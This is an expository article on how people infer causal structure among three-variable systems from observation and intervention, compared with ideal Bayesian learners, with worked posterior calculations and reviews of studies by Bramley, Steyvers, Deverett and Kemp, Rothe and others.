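# How closely people learn causal structure from data and interventions compared with ideal Bayesian learners

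## Three-variable causal graphs and the tasks used to study them

Causal structure learning means working out from evidence which parts of a system cause changes in which others, as when a parent tries to tell whether a new soap or a bowl of strawberries caused a child's rash. To study this ability, psychologists build a small artificial system, usually with three variables, and ask volunteers to infer its hidden causal links by watching the system run or by intervening on it. Because the system is small and its rules are exact, a computer can calculate what the same evidence supports. This computed standard, the ideal Bayesian learner, assigns a probability to every possible causal structure and uses Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities as data arrive. Researchers have compared people with this learner, or close variants of it, since the early 2000s.

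*Learning, prediction and causal Bayes nets* (Glymour) describes the design that dominated older experiments, in which participants saw some potential causes, then an effect, and rated how strongly each cause produced it. The design fixed which variables were causes and which was the effect, so participants did not have to work this out. From about 1980, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists developed causal Bayes nets, a theory that represents causal hypotheses as diagrams with probabilities attached. This gave psychologists a way to ask people for the whole diagram.

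### Lights, links and graphs

Suppose a panel has three lights, A, B and C, and each comes on by itself 10% of the time. This is the background rate, the probability that a variable activates with no active cause in the system. Hidden wires may also connect the lights. If a wire runs from A to B, a lit A switches B on 80% of the time. This is the causal strength, the probability that an active cause produces its effect when nothing else does. When A is lit, B stays dark only if the wire fails and B also doesn't come on by itself, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so B lights 82% of the time. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink trained their participants on these figures in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*.

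A causal graph of the panel has a node for each light and a link, drawn as an arrow, for each wire. In *A theory of causal learning in children*, Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) define a link by an imaginary experiment. X has a link to Y if changing X from outside changes the probability of Y while every other variable in the graph is held at some fixed setting. Links are therefore direct, so wires from A to B and from B to C do not create a link from A to C, even though A affects C. The standard graphs also contain no loops, so following the arrows away from a light never leads back to it.

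A graph with one link, A→B, leaves C unconnected. Two links can form a chain, A→B→C, in which A affects C only through B. For example, bronchitis causes a cough, and the cough causes insomnia. Two links can also form a common cause, B←A→C, as when smoking both yellows the teeth and causes lung cancer, or a common effect, A→B←C, as when either a burglar or the neighbour's cat can set off an alarm. With three links the graph is fully connected, a chain with a direct link added from its start to its end. For example, a party leads a guest to drink wine, and the wine and the excitement of the party each keep the guest awake.

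Three variables can form 25 causal graphs without loops. Each of the three pairs can have a link in one direction, a link in the other, or no link, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs, and two of those are loops. Four variables allow 543 loop-free graphs and five allow 29,281. For six, OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 3,781,503.

Experiments stay small mainly because the number of possible graphs grows so quickly with the number of variables. This makes the task harder for participants, who have to find one graph among the candidates. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues point out in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* that it also makes the task harder for the ideal learner. To choose the most useful test of a system, an exact learner has to consider every graph together with every way of fixing some variables on or off and every result that could follow. That makes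 1,600 combinations for three variables and about 30 million for five. Three is also the smallest number of variables that permits an indirect cause, which makes it the smallest interesting case.

### What passive data can and cannot settle

Someone who only watches the panel has to infer its causal structure from which lights tend to be on together. Two variables X and Y are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probability of the other, or formally, when P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y) for all their values. In the chain A→B→C, with the figures above, C is on 69% of the time when A is on and 17% when A is off, so A and C are dependent.

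Now keep only the occasions when B is on. C is on in 82% of them, whether A is on or off. Among the occasions when B is off, C is on in 10%, again whatever A is doing. A and C are conditionally independent given B:

P(C | A, B) = P(C | B)

Psychologists also say that B "screens off" A from C. *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) gives a medical example in which a doctor who knows that Jim has a cough learns nothing more about Jim's chances of insomnia by finding out that he has bronchitis.

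The common effect A→B←C shows the opposite pattern. A and C are independent, since neither has a cause in the graph, but they become dependent once we condition on B. When B is on, A is on 48% of the time if C is off and 12% of the time if C is on. Similarly, a householder who hears the alarm has less reason to suspect a burglar after seeing the cat on the wire.

These patterns are the raw material for inferring a graph from observation, and they run out quickly. Suppose the true graph is the common cause with B at its source, A←B→C. Here too A and C are dependent, and here too they become independent given B. The match goes deeper than that. Under the chain, the probability of any combination of lights is

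P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

The first two terms multiply to P(A, B), which equally well equals P(B) × P(A | B). So the same number can be written as

P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B)

and this is the formula for the common cause. For every chain there is a common cause, with suitably adjusted rates and strengths, that produces every combination of lights equally often. The same goes for the reversed chain, C→B→A.

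Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, stress that no amount of observational data can distinguish them. A chain and a common cause are equivalent only if they have the same middle light. The chain A→B→C and the common cause B←A→C have different middle lights, so an observer with enough data can tell them apart.

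Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and contain the same common effects whose two causes are not linked (Radhakrishnan, Solus and Uhler, 2017, *Counting Markov Equivalence Classes for DAG Models on Trees*). This test sorts the 25 three-variable graphs into 11 classes.

| Graph | Example | Number among the 25 | Graphs equivalent to the example |
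|---|---|---|---|
| No links | A, B, C separate | 1 | None |
| Single link | A→B | 6 | B→A |
| Chain | A→B→C | 6 | C→B→A; A←B→C |
| Common cause | B←A→C | 3 | B→A→C; C→A→B |
| Common effect | A→B←C | 3 | None |
| Fully connected | A→B, B→C, A→C | 6 | The other five fully connected graphs |

A learner can identify a common effect from observational data alone, but can only narrow a chain to three possible graphs and a fully connected graph to six.

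Equivalent graphs imply the same independences, but an observer who knows more than the independences can sometimes tell them apart. This matters for the experiments. Suppose every light has a background rate of 10% and every wire a strength of 80%. Lights A, B and C are then on 10%, 17% and 22% of the time in the chain A→B→C, and 17%, 10% and 17% of the time in the common cause A←B→C. Someone who knew these rates in advance could tell the two graphs apart by counting how often each light is on. Lagnado and Sloman note another exception, for systems in which an effect never occurs without its cause. If no light downstream of another can come on by itself, seeing A lit and B dark even once rules out the common cause but not the chain.

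### Acting on the system

Intervening is a more reliable way to identify causal structure than observing. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Bramley and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm. An alarm that goes off by itself is evidence of a burglary, but a householder who switches it on learns nothing about whether there is a burglar. Breaking into the house, however, tests whether the alarm works.

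The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this intuition into a rule he calls graph surgery. To work out what follows from setting a variable, one deletes every arrow leading into it, leaves the others alone, and applies ordinary probability to the altered graph. Pearl writes do(X) for setting X, to distinguish it from seeing X. On the panel, if the graph is A→B→C and an observer sees B on, the probability that A is on rises from 10% to 48%. If the observer switches B on by hand, it stays at 10%. C comes on 82% of the time in both cases, because the arrow from B to C is still there. In *Causal Learning*, Gopnik (2024) makes the same point with smokers, whose stained fingers predict lung cancer even though washing them does not lower the risk.

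That asymmetry makes it possible to distinguish equivalent graphs. Under the chain A→B→C, switching B on leaves light A at 10% and raises C to 82%. Under the common cause A←B→C, it raises both to 82%. Under the reversed chain C→B→A, it raises A to 82% and leaves C at 10%. Repeating this test a few times is enough to tell apart three graphs that passive observation cannot separate.

Switching one variable on and leaving the rest free does little to distinguish a chain (A→B→C) from a fully connected graph, which also has a direct link from A to C. If the links never fail, switching A on turns on B and C under both graphs. With unreliable links, C comes on 69% of the time under the chain and 94% under the fully connected graph, so a single test will seldom settle the question. A controlled intervention, which switches A on and holds B off, separates the graphs better. It blocks the route through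 B, so C comes on 10% of the time under the chain and 82% under the fully connected graph. Scientists do the same thing when they hold a confounding factor constant.

Some actions don't count as interventions in this sense. Gopnik and colleagues imagine someone who drinks wine in the evening to see whether it causes insomnia, unaware that a worried spouse has refilled half the bottles with grape drink. The experiment fails because deciding to drink doesn't determine whether the person drinks wine. It would also fail if the stress of experimenting kept the person awake. Laboratory tasks avoid these problems because clicking on a light sets that light and directly affects nothing else.

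### The standard task and its scoring

The experiment by Bramley and colleagues is a good example of these tasks. Participants saw three unlabeled grey circles in random positions on a screen and learned that hidden causal connections might run between them. The instructions taught the 10% and 80% figures through explanation and practice, and anyone who failed a short comprehension quiz had to start the instructions again. On each test, participants could click any of the circles to fix it on or off, leave the others free, and press a button to see which ones lit up. They could then mark their best guess for each pair as no link, a link one way, or a link the other way. After twelve tests, they had to commit to an answer. There were five problems, one each for the single link, the chain, the common cause, the common effect and the fully connected graph. Participants earned one dollar plus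 20 cents for every pair they answered correctly.

Other studies change parts of the task. Lagnado and Sloman presented the problem as rocket tests or perfume chemistry, gave people 50 trials, and had them choose among five candidate graphs. Participants only watched in one condition and could set one of the variables in the other. *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003) offered 18 candidates. *Learning Deterministic Causal Networks from Observational Data* (Deverett and Kemp, 2012) allowed no interventions. Its participants saw which of several particle detectors had switched on together and drew the graph they thought responsible. The study also permitted loops, which raises the number of three-variable graphs from 25 to 64.

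Researchers score the answers in two ways. Scoring by links gives a point for each pair of variables the participant gets right, including pairs correctly marked as having no link. With three options per pair, guessing gets one pair in three right on average, or 5 points out of 15 over five problems. Scoring by whole graphs gives credit only when all three pairs are right, which happens by guessing 1 time in 27, or 3.7% of the time.

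Scoring by links and scoring by whole graphs can rate the same answer quite differently. Someone who draws a fully connected graph when the true graph is a chain gets two of the three pairs right but scores zero for the whole graph. In Bramley and colleagues' five problems, a participant who marked "no link" everywhere would score 5 points, the same as expected from guessing, and never get a graph right. Chance accuracy also depends on the answer format. It is one in five for Lagnado and Sloman's menu and one in 18 for the menu Steyvers and colleagues used, so raw percentages correct from different laboratories cannot be compared directly.

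## How an ideal Bayesian learner infers the graph

The ideal learner starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate graph before any test. After a test, it calculates each graph's likelihood, which is how probable the result was under that graph. It multiplies each graph's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The result depends on the prior and on the rule that turns a graph into probabilities for the lights, both of which the psychologist has to choose for the learner.

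### The noisy-OR rule

A light with one active cause comes on 82% of the time. In the fully connected graph C has two causes, A and B, so the learner also has to know how often C lights when both are on. Bramley and colleagues use the noisy-OR rule, which is common in computer science and statistics too:

P(on) = 1 − (1 − background rate) × (1 − strength)^k

Here, k is the number of the light's causes that are on. A light stays dark only if it doesn't come on by itself and all its active causes fail to turn it on, so the rule multiplies those chances of failure together and subtracts the product from 1. On the panel, the chance that a light is on is 10% with no active cause, 82% with one and 96.4% with two. The "or" in the rule's name is the logical "or", because if links never failed and no light ever came on by itself, a light would be on exactly when at least one of its causes was on.

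Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, set out the assumptions behind this rule. Causes only raise the probability of their effects, the background rate and the strengths stay constant, and each cause has its own independent chance to act. The standard Bayesian algorithms in computer science assume much less. They give a light a separate probability for every combination of its causes (four for a light with two causes), so the causes can interact in any way. This leaves more unknown numbers to learn from the same data.

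Participants may assume a rule other than noisy-OR. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a study by the psychologist Michael Waldmann in which a yellow drink raised an animal's heart rate by 3 points and a blue one by 7, and people had to predict the effect of a mixture. Their predictions depended on whether Waldmann had told them that the drinks worked through their taste or their strength. On the panel, a person might suppose that C lights only when both A and B are on. If C stays dark with A on and B held off, that person has no evidence against a link from A to C, although under noisy-OR this would be strong evidence. Bramley and colleagues address this by teaching participants the rule in the instructions, at least for a light with a single cause.

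### Bayes' theorem for graphs

For a graph g and a set of results D, the posterior is

P(g | D) = P(D | g) × P(g) / Σ P(D | g′) × P(g′)

where the sum runs over all the candidate graphs g′.

The likelihood of a single test, P(D | g), is the product of one factor for each light the participant left free. Each factor is the noisy-OR probability of the light's final state, given the states of its causes. Graph surgery leaves out the factor for any light the participant set by hand, because that light's state is not evidence about its causes.

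If all three lights are on and nobody touched them, the likelihood under the chain A→B→C is 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.067. It is the same under the reversed chain C→B→A, so the observation doesn't distinguish them. If someone switched A on, the factor for A drops out of both likelihoods. The likelihood under A→B→C is then 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672. Under the reversed chain, C must come on by itself and then light B, which has probability 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.2 to 1 in favour of A→B→C.

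When the learner runs several tests, it multiplies their likelihoods. It can store every result and calculate the posterior once at the end, or update after each test and use that posterior as the prior for the next. Both methods give the same probabilities, regardless of the order of the tests.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum note two common priors over graphs. One, the uniform prior, gives every graph the same probability. The other gives lower probability to graphs with more links. The simulated learners in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, by Bramley and colleagues, start from the uniform prior.

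### A worked example

Take three candidates, each with a prior of one third: the chain A→B→C, the common cause B←A→C, and the fully connected graph with A→B, B→C and A→C. In all three A causes B and has some influence on C, so they are hard to tell apart. The learner switches A on and leaves the other two lights free. The outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Chain | Common cause | Fully connected |
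|---|---|---|---|
| B on, C on | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.790 |
| B on, C off | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| B off, C on | 0.018 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| B off, C off | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Suppose B and C both light, which is the most probable outcome under every graph. For the chain and the common cause, the likelihood is 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672. For the fully connected graph, it is 0.82 × 0.964 = 0.790, because C has two active causes. Dividing each likelihood by their total, 2.135, gives probabilities of 31.5% for the chain, 31.5% for the common cause and 37.0% for the fully connected graph. Each graph started at 33.3%, so the learner's beliefs have barely changed.

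The outcomes in which B stays dark are more useful, but they occur in only 18% of such tests. C lighting without B is 8.2 times as probable under the common cause or the fully connected graph as under the chain. Both lights staying dark is 5 times as probable under the chain as under either of the other two graphs.

The learner switches A on again and holds B off, and C stays off. Under the chain, C has no active cause, so the likelihood is 0.9. Under the other two graphs, C has one active cause, A, and the likelihood is 0.18. Multiplying these likelihoods by the current probabilities gives 0.283 for the chain, 0.057 for the common cause and 0.067 for the fully connected graph. After rescaling, the chain has a probability of about 70%.

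| Stage | Chain | Common cause | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A on: B and C light | 31.5% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| A on, B held off: C dark | 69.7% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| The same again: C dark | 92.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

If C had lit on the first controlled test, the chain would have fallen to 5%.

Each controlled test in which C stays dark multiplies the odds of the chain against either rival by 0.9 / 0.18 = 5, and each one in which C lights up divides them by 0.82 / 0.1 = 8.2. Because the lights are noisy, a run of tests will often contain both results. Three dark Cs and one lit C still favour the chain, by 125 / 8.2, or about 15 to 1. If the chain is the true graph, C stays dark in nine controlled tests out of ten, and the odds grow by a factor of about 3.4 per test on average. Switching on A alone is much slower, multiplying the chain's odds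 against the fully connected graph by only about 1.4 per test. From even odds, a learner typically needs two or three controlled tests to reach 20 to 1, or eight or nine tests that switch on A alone.

Repeating these controlled tests cannot distinguish the common cause from the fully connected graph, because C has the same single cause in both graphs when B is held off. To tell them apart, the learner has to switch B on and hold A off. C then lights 82% of the time under the fully connected graph and 10% under the common cause.

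The prior also affects the result. If each extra link halves a graph's prior, the chain and the common cause start at 40% each and the fully connected graph at 20%, and the two tests raise the chain to 76% instead of 70%. The list of candidates matters more. If the learner starts with all 25 loop-free graphs at 4% each, the same tests raise the chain to only 28%, although no other graph exceeds 7%. Choosing the chain from three graphs and drawing it on a blank panel are therefore different tasks, and a fair benchmark has to use the same list of candidates as the participant.

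### When the learner does not know the strengths

All of this assumed that the learner knows the 10% and the 80%. In one experiment in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley and colleagues didn't give 111 undergraduates those figures, telling them only that the connections don't always work and that lights sometimes come on by chance.

An ideal learner deals with unknown rates by averaging over them. It takes a possible pair of values for the strength and the background rate, computes the likelihood of all the results so far, and weights it by how plausible that pair was beforehand. Then it does the same for every other pair and adds up:

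P(D | g) = ∫ P(D | g, strength, background) × p(strength, background)

The same unknown rates apply to every test, so the learner has to average the probability of the whole run of results over those rates, not separately for each test. Bramley and colleagues approximated this average by drawing 1,000 random pairs of values for the rates.

Averaging over the rates weakens the evidence considerably. If the learner treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for both rates, a dark C with A on and B held off favours the chain by only 2 to 1, down from 5 to 1. A lit C in the same test favours a direct link by 1.5 to 1, down from 8.2 to 1. In the two-test example, the chain ends with a probability of 56%.

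Not knowing the rates weakens the evidence more when the learner repeats one test. If C stays dark ten times in a row, known rates favour the chain by 5^10, or nearly ten million to 1. With unknown rates the figure is only 11 to 1, since a direct link that hardly ever works would also leave C dark ten times. If C lights all ten times, the evidence favours a direct link by only 3 to 1, because a high background rate would light C without A.

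The remedy is a control condition, as in a scientific experiment. Suppose C lights in all five tests with A on and B held off. The odds for a direct link are then 2.45 to 1. If the learner adds five tests with A and B both held off, and C stays dark in all of them, the odds rise to about 92 to 1. The extra tests alone favour neither graph, because they are equally likely under both. They raise the odds by making a high background rate very improbable.

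Expectations about the rates can also help a learner tell graphs apart. Lu and colleagues (2008) proposed that people expect causes to be few and individually strong, and found that a Bayesian model with this "sparse and strong" prior accounted for people's judgments of how strong a cause is and whether a link exists. On the panel, a learner who is sure that any link works at least half the time can't attribute ten dark Cs to a weak link. For that learner, those ten trials favour the chain by more than 11,000 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for a learner with no such expectations.

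Such differences could make a benchmark look arbitrary. To check, Bramley and colleagues computed the ideal answers with no expectations about either rate, with an expectation of strong links, and with an expectation of strong links and little background activity. The choice made little difference to the ideal learner's accuracy when it had six tests per problem, in the participants' own mixture. Not knowing the rates didn't hurt participants much either. They got 61% of the links right, compared with 56% for people in an earlier experiment who had learned the rates first. The comparison is loose because one group were undergraduates and the other were online workers.

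Unknown rates also make it unclear what people are judging when a psychologist asks them about a cause. Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued in *Structure learning in human causal induction* that the two leading theories of the time only estimated the strength of a link in a fixed graph, and that people also have to work out whether the link belongs in the graph. In *Structure and strength in causal induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) developed this idea into a measure called causal support, which compares a graph with the link to one without it.

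In an experiment by Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng, people saw 16 cases, half with the possible cause and half without, and judged how strong the cause was. Some of the causes made no difference to how often the effect occurred. Estimates of strength are close to zero for all of these causes, but people rated them lower when the effect was rarer overall.

The Bayesian comparison shows why that could be sensible. If the effect occurs in none of the 16 cases, the cause was present eight times without producing it, and the odds are 9 to 1 against a link, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. If the effect occurs in all 16 cases, it also occurs without the cause, so the data reveal little about whether the cause can produce it. The odds are then close to even, about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a link. Rating the second cause higher would therefore be reasonable as a judgement of whether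 a link exists, though wrong as a judgement of its strength.

### Three benchmarks

According to a review, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), people can work out which variable causes which, but they may take longer and make more mistakes than an ideal learner. "Ideal learner" can mean at least three different things in this literature, and what a gap between people and the ideal means depends on which one is used.

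One benchmark is an ideal learner that sees only the participant's own data. The researcher computes the posterior from the tests the participant ran and their results, then finds the best answer given that evidence. Any gap between this answer and the participant's comes from how the participant used the evidence, such as forgetting some of it or misjudging what it implied. This benchmark doesn't measure the quality of the tests. Someone who fixed all three lights on every test would never see anything happen, so the posterior would stay equal to the prior, the ideal learner would have to guess, and the participant's own guesses would look perfectly rational by this standard.

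To catch the mistake, the researcher needs a learner that also chooses its tests. Bramley and colleagues simulated several in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*. Before each test, the learner calculated the expected benefit of every possible intervention and picked the best one. The researchers tried three definitions of benefit: a larger payment, a better chance of getting the whole graph right, and information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the graph. The choice of definition made little difference to the final score, and all three learners averaged over 14 points out of 15. Looking two tests ahead instead of one also barely changed the scores.

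The gap between the simulated tester and a participant combines the effects of choosing poor tests and using the results poorly. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing both with the ideal reader. The gap between the simulated tester and the ideal reader is what the participant lost by choosing worse tests, and the gap between the ideal reader and the participant is what they lost by using the results poorly. Because the outcomes depend partly on chance, this works for averages over many problems but not for a single problem.

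The third benchmark is a learner that computes the posterior exactly but answers by sampling from it, so it names a graph with a probability of 70% in 70% of its answers. After the two tests in the worked example, a learner that always names the most probable graph says "chain" and is right 70% of the time. The sampler is right only 53% of the time, even though its posterior is exact, because it sometimes names one of the other two graphs.

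This makes the sampler a useful comparison when a group's answers are scattered. If the answers are spread in the same proportions as the posterior, people may be inferring correctly and making errors only when they pick an answer. Bramley and colleagues also used a sampler of this kind to check individuals in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. The sampler draws a fresh answer after every test, so its answers jump about. If a participant's answers change much less between tests, sampling can't be the whole explanation.

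An ideal learner's best answer depends on how answers are scored. Under the prior that favours graphs with fewer links, after the first test, in which B and C both lit, the chain and the common cause each have a probability of 38.6% and the fully connected graph has 22.7%. A learner paid only for a completely correct graph should name the chain or the common cause. A learner paid for each correct pair, as the participants were, should draw the fully connected graph. That answer gets an expected 2.23 pairs right, compared with 2.00 for either of the others, because the fully connected graph matches each of them on two pairs, while they match each other on only one. A participant who draws too many links could therefore be misreading the evidence or responding sensibly to the payment scheme.

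Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, also use ideal learners to detect people's prior knowledge. Because an ideal learner makes the best possible use of its data, people who reach a conclusion from less data than it needs must be drawing on knowledge that the psychologist left out of its prior. Suppose participants who don't know the rates see C stay dark three times, with A on and B held off, and confidently rule out a direct link from A to C. The odds against the link are only 4 to 1 for a learner with no expectations about strength, which makes their confidence look hasty, but 32 to 1 for a learner that expects links to work at least half the time.

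## Learning the graph from observation alone

Learning by watching the panel is slow because all three lights usually stay dark. With a background rate of 10%, this happens in 73% of observations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This probability is the same under all 25 graphs, since a link has no effect until its cause comes on, so a dark panel gives no evidence about the graph to a learner who knows the rates. At least one light comes on in only about 14 of every 50 observations.

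Those 14 can still settle a lot. Compare the common cause A←B→C with the common effect A→B←C, using the panel's usual figures:

| Lights on | Common cause A←B→C | Common effect A→B←C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| All three | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| B and one other | 3.0% | 14.8% |
| A alone or C alone | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| B alone | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| A and C without B | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Seeing all three lights on favours the common cause, and seeing B on with only one neighbour favours the common effect. A learner who knows the rates and considers only these two graphs needs about eight observations on average, including those with no lights on, to move from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the correct graph. After 50 observations, it would choose the wrong graph less than 1% of the time, so if people fail at a problem like this, a shortage of evidence isn't the reason.

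### The case that watching is not enough

Steyvers, Tenenbaum, Wagenmakers and Blum framed problems of this kind as a story about mind reading. Participants saw the thoughts of three aliens and had to judge who was reading whose mind. A thought passes from the mind being read to the reader, so the arrow in the graph points to the reader. If A and C both read B's mind, the graph is a common cause, and all three aliens will often share a thought. If B reads both A and C, the graph is a common effect, and B will tend to match one of them at a time.

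Across three inference tasks, Steyvers and colleagues found that people could "to some degree" tell competing hypotheses apart by watching, and that they improved substantially once they could intervene. They concluded that people can make rational causal inferences, given psychologically reasonable assumptions about how they represent the problem and reasonable limits on how much they can compute. Deverett and Kemp later pointed out that learners in these tasks had trouble distinguishing common-cause structures from common-effect structures.

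People did worse in other experiments. In a 2004 study by Lagnado and Sloman, participants who watched 50 trials of a noisy three-variable system did no better than chance at choosing its graph from a list, according to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*.

*How well is causal structure inferred from cooccurrence information?* (White, 2006) found that people struggled to infer causal structure even from data without noise. Its five experiments used two systems of five entities each, presented as species in a nature reserve whose populations changed together. Participants read sentences about which populations had changed and tried to work out which species affected which. The systems were fully deterministic and contained no indirect causes. Few participants succeeded even with guidance on how to infer structure from patterns of co-occurrence, and nobody worked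 out both systems without it. Participants relied more on the order in which things happened than on co-occurrence, although White had given them no advice about using order.

In 2009 Fernbach and Sloman wrote, citing all three of these studies, that "observation of covariation is insufficient for most participants to recover causal structure". Covariation is the tendency of variables to change together, and it is the only evidence available to an observer without timing information or interventions.

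It's a reasonable summary of those experiments. It is harder to say whether it holds for people in general or only for the particular systems psychologists had been showing them, and later researchers disagreed about this.

### Systems that people can read

The particle detectors in Deverett and Kemp's study differed from the aliens in two ways. An active detector always activated every detector it pointed to. And the particles were so rare that only one detector could switch on by itself at a time, so each pattern had a single root cause. The 36 participants, from Carnegie Mellon University, learned both facts from the cover story and an example before they started.

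These two rules make individual observations far more informative. Under each graph, the pattern depends entirely on which detector started it:

| Graph | A starts | B starts | C starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause A←B→C | A | A, B, C | C |
| Common effect A→B←C | A, B | B | B, C |
| Chain A→B→C | A, B, C | B, C | C |
| Reversed chain C→B→A | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| Fully connected A→B, B→C, A→C | A, B, C | B, C | C |

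The two chains and the common cause are Markov equivalent, so in general they can't be told apart by their independences alone. Here, though, each structure produces a different set of patterns, so seeing B and C on without A rules out the reversed chain and the common cause.

The chain and the fully connected graph have identical rows because links never fail, so a direct link from A to C adds nothing to a route that already works every time. Observation alone therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs. If labels are ignored, the 64 possible graphs produce only nine kinds of data set. Success in this experiment means drawing a graph that fits the patterns, which may not be the graph that produced them.

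By that standard people did very well. Each participant worked through 32 problems with three detectors, and in every case the paper plots, the most common answer fitted the data. Only one graph fits in some cases, including the common cause and the common effect, and all 36 participants drew both of those correctly.

The last two problems used White's five-species structures, with detectors in place of species. Participants reliably found these too. Deverett and Kemp suggest that their scenario was more intuitive than changing animal populations, and they note that their participants had just had 32 rounds of practice. The screen probably helped as well, because it kept every observation in view and added each arrow a participant drew to the picture of every observation, which made mismatches easy to spot. The failures of White's participants therefore don't mean that people can't learn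 such structures. But the comparison doesn't reveal which of these differences mattered, because they all changed at once.

People reasoned accurately after learning from the cover story that links never fail and that causes are rare. So the result also doesn't show whether they would assume either thing about a system nobody had described to them.

### Either condition will do

Deverett and Kemp's detectors were both deterministic and limited to one root cause per pattern, so their experiment could not separate the effects of these two conditions. Rothe, Deverett and colleagues (2018) tested them separately in the four experiments of *Successful structure learning from observational data*. People performed well when either condition held alone, but poorly when neither did.

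Either condition might be enough because it makes some patterns impossible under some graphs, so a learner can rule out a graph after seeing one such pattern, without keeping statistics. If links never fail but several lights on the panel can come on by themselves at once, seeing A on and B off once rules out a link from A to B. If links sometimes fail but only one light can start a pattern, seeing A and B on together once proves that they are connected, either because one affects the other or because C affects both.

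On the ordinary panel, lights can come on by themselves and links can fail, so each of the eight patterns has some chance of appearing under all 25 graphs. The learner has to notice that a pattern is appearing more often than it should, which requires some record of how often every pattern has appeared. This is much more demanding for someone watching 50 trials.

The panel is closer to the single-root condition than it looks, though. Two or more lights come on by themselves in only about 10% of the observations with any light on. Deverett and Kemp left this intermediate case, where links are strong but imperfect and patterns usually have one root, for future studies.

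The two assumptions can also conflict. Suppose someone sees A alone, then B alone, then A and B together, with C dark throughout. If links never fail, the first observation rules out A→B and the second rules out B→A, so A and B must each have come on by itself in the third. If only one light can come on by itself each time, a link must have failed earlier. A fifth experiment by Rothe and colleagues suggests that people don't systematically give up one assumption to keep the other.

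The single-root condition limits how many variables start on their own at the same time, and it allows an effect to have several causes. In the common effect A→B←C, B has two causes, but the graph satisfies the condition as long as A and C never start together. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* summarises the finding differently, as better learning when each effect has few causes. Deverett and Kemp distinguish the two conditions when they compare their assumption with the "sparse and strong" prior of Lu and colleagues, who expected each effect to have at most one strong cause.

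### Possible and probable

Many graphs can produce the same data, but with different probabilities. Suppose all three detectors come on together, three times in a row. Of the 64 graphs, 51 can produce that pattern, including the chain A→B→C. But the chain produces it only if A starts all three times, which has a probability of 1 in 27. In 18 graphs, including the loop A→B→C→A, any detector sets off the other two, so the pattern is certain.

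Deverett and Kemp used this difference to compare people with two Bayesian models. One model only checked whether a graph could have produced the data, while the other also considered how probable the graph made the data. The first gives the 18 graphs a combined probability of 35%, however many times the pattern appears. The second gives them 56% after one observation, 84% after three and 96% after six. People behaved like the second model, choosing these graphs more often and becoming more confident in their answers as the pattern repeated.

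Even that model does not favor any of the 18 graphs, whereas people overwhelmingly chose three of them, the two loops and the graph with arrows running both ways between every pair. These are the most symmetric graphs, because their labels can be swapped or rotated in the most ways without changing the graph. Deverett and Kemp therefore gave each graph a prior proportional to the number of such relabellings, by analogy with people's taste for symmetric shapes. The resulting predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.93 across the 32 three-detector problems, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the three simpler versions of the model.

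The symmetry prior describes the participants and does not belong in the benchmark, because nothing in the cover story implied that the networks would be symmetric. Often the preference does not reduce accuracy, since someone choosing among 18 equally probable graphs is as likely to be right with the most symmetric one as with any other. It would reduce accuracy if it led people to choose a symmetric graph over a more probable asymmetric one.

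Rothe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018, finding their data "broadly consistent" with a Bayesian model that favours graphs that make the observations probable, not merely possible. So an ideal learner that shares people's assumptions can account for much of what they do on these problems. False assumptions can't explain every poor result, though, because White's systems were fully deterministic and few of his participants worked them out.

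### Assuming that causes are sufficient

An assumption about how causes work can also identify the direction of a causal link when the independences in the data do not settle it. Suppose an observer watches two lights, A and B, 20 times. Both are on 8 times, B is on alone 6 times, and both are off 6 times, so A is never on without B.

In the 20 observations, A and B come on together 8 times, B comes on alone 6 times, and neither comes on 6 times. One explanation is that A causes B: A comes on 40% of the time and always turns B on, and B comes on by itself in half of the remaining cases. The other is that B causes A: B comes on 70% of the time and turns A on in 8 cases out of 14, and A never comes on by itself. Both explanations reproduce the observed frequencies exactly because A→B and B→A are Markov equivalent.

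Most people would probably say that A causes B. That answer assumes that causes are sufficient, so an effect always follows when its cause is present. A never occurred without B, but B occurred six times without A, so if B caused A, it would have failed to produce its effect six times. Someone who instead assumes that causes are necessary, so an effect never occurs without its cause, should conclude from the same data that B causes A, because if A caused B, B would have occurred six times without its cause.

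Mayrhofer and Waldmann, who set out these two kinds of prior in 2011, proposed that people handle the sufficiency assumption with a simple rule: choose the graph with the fewest broken links, meaning cases in which a cause is present but its effect is absent. They too reported that people can learn structure by watching, contrary to the pessimistic reading. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites their 2016 work as part of the evidence that people do better when a system has little or no noise.

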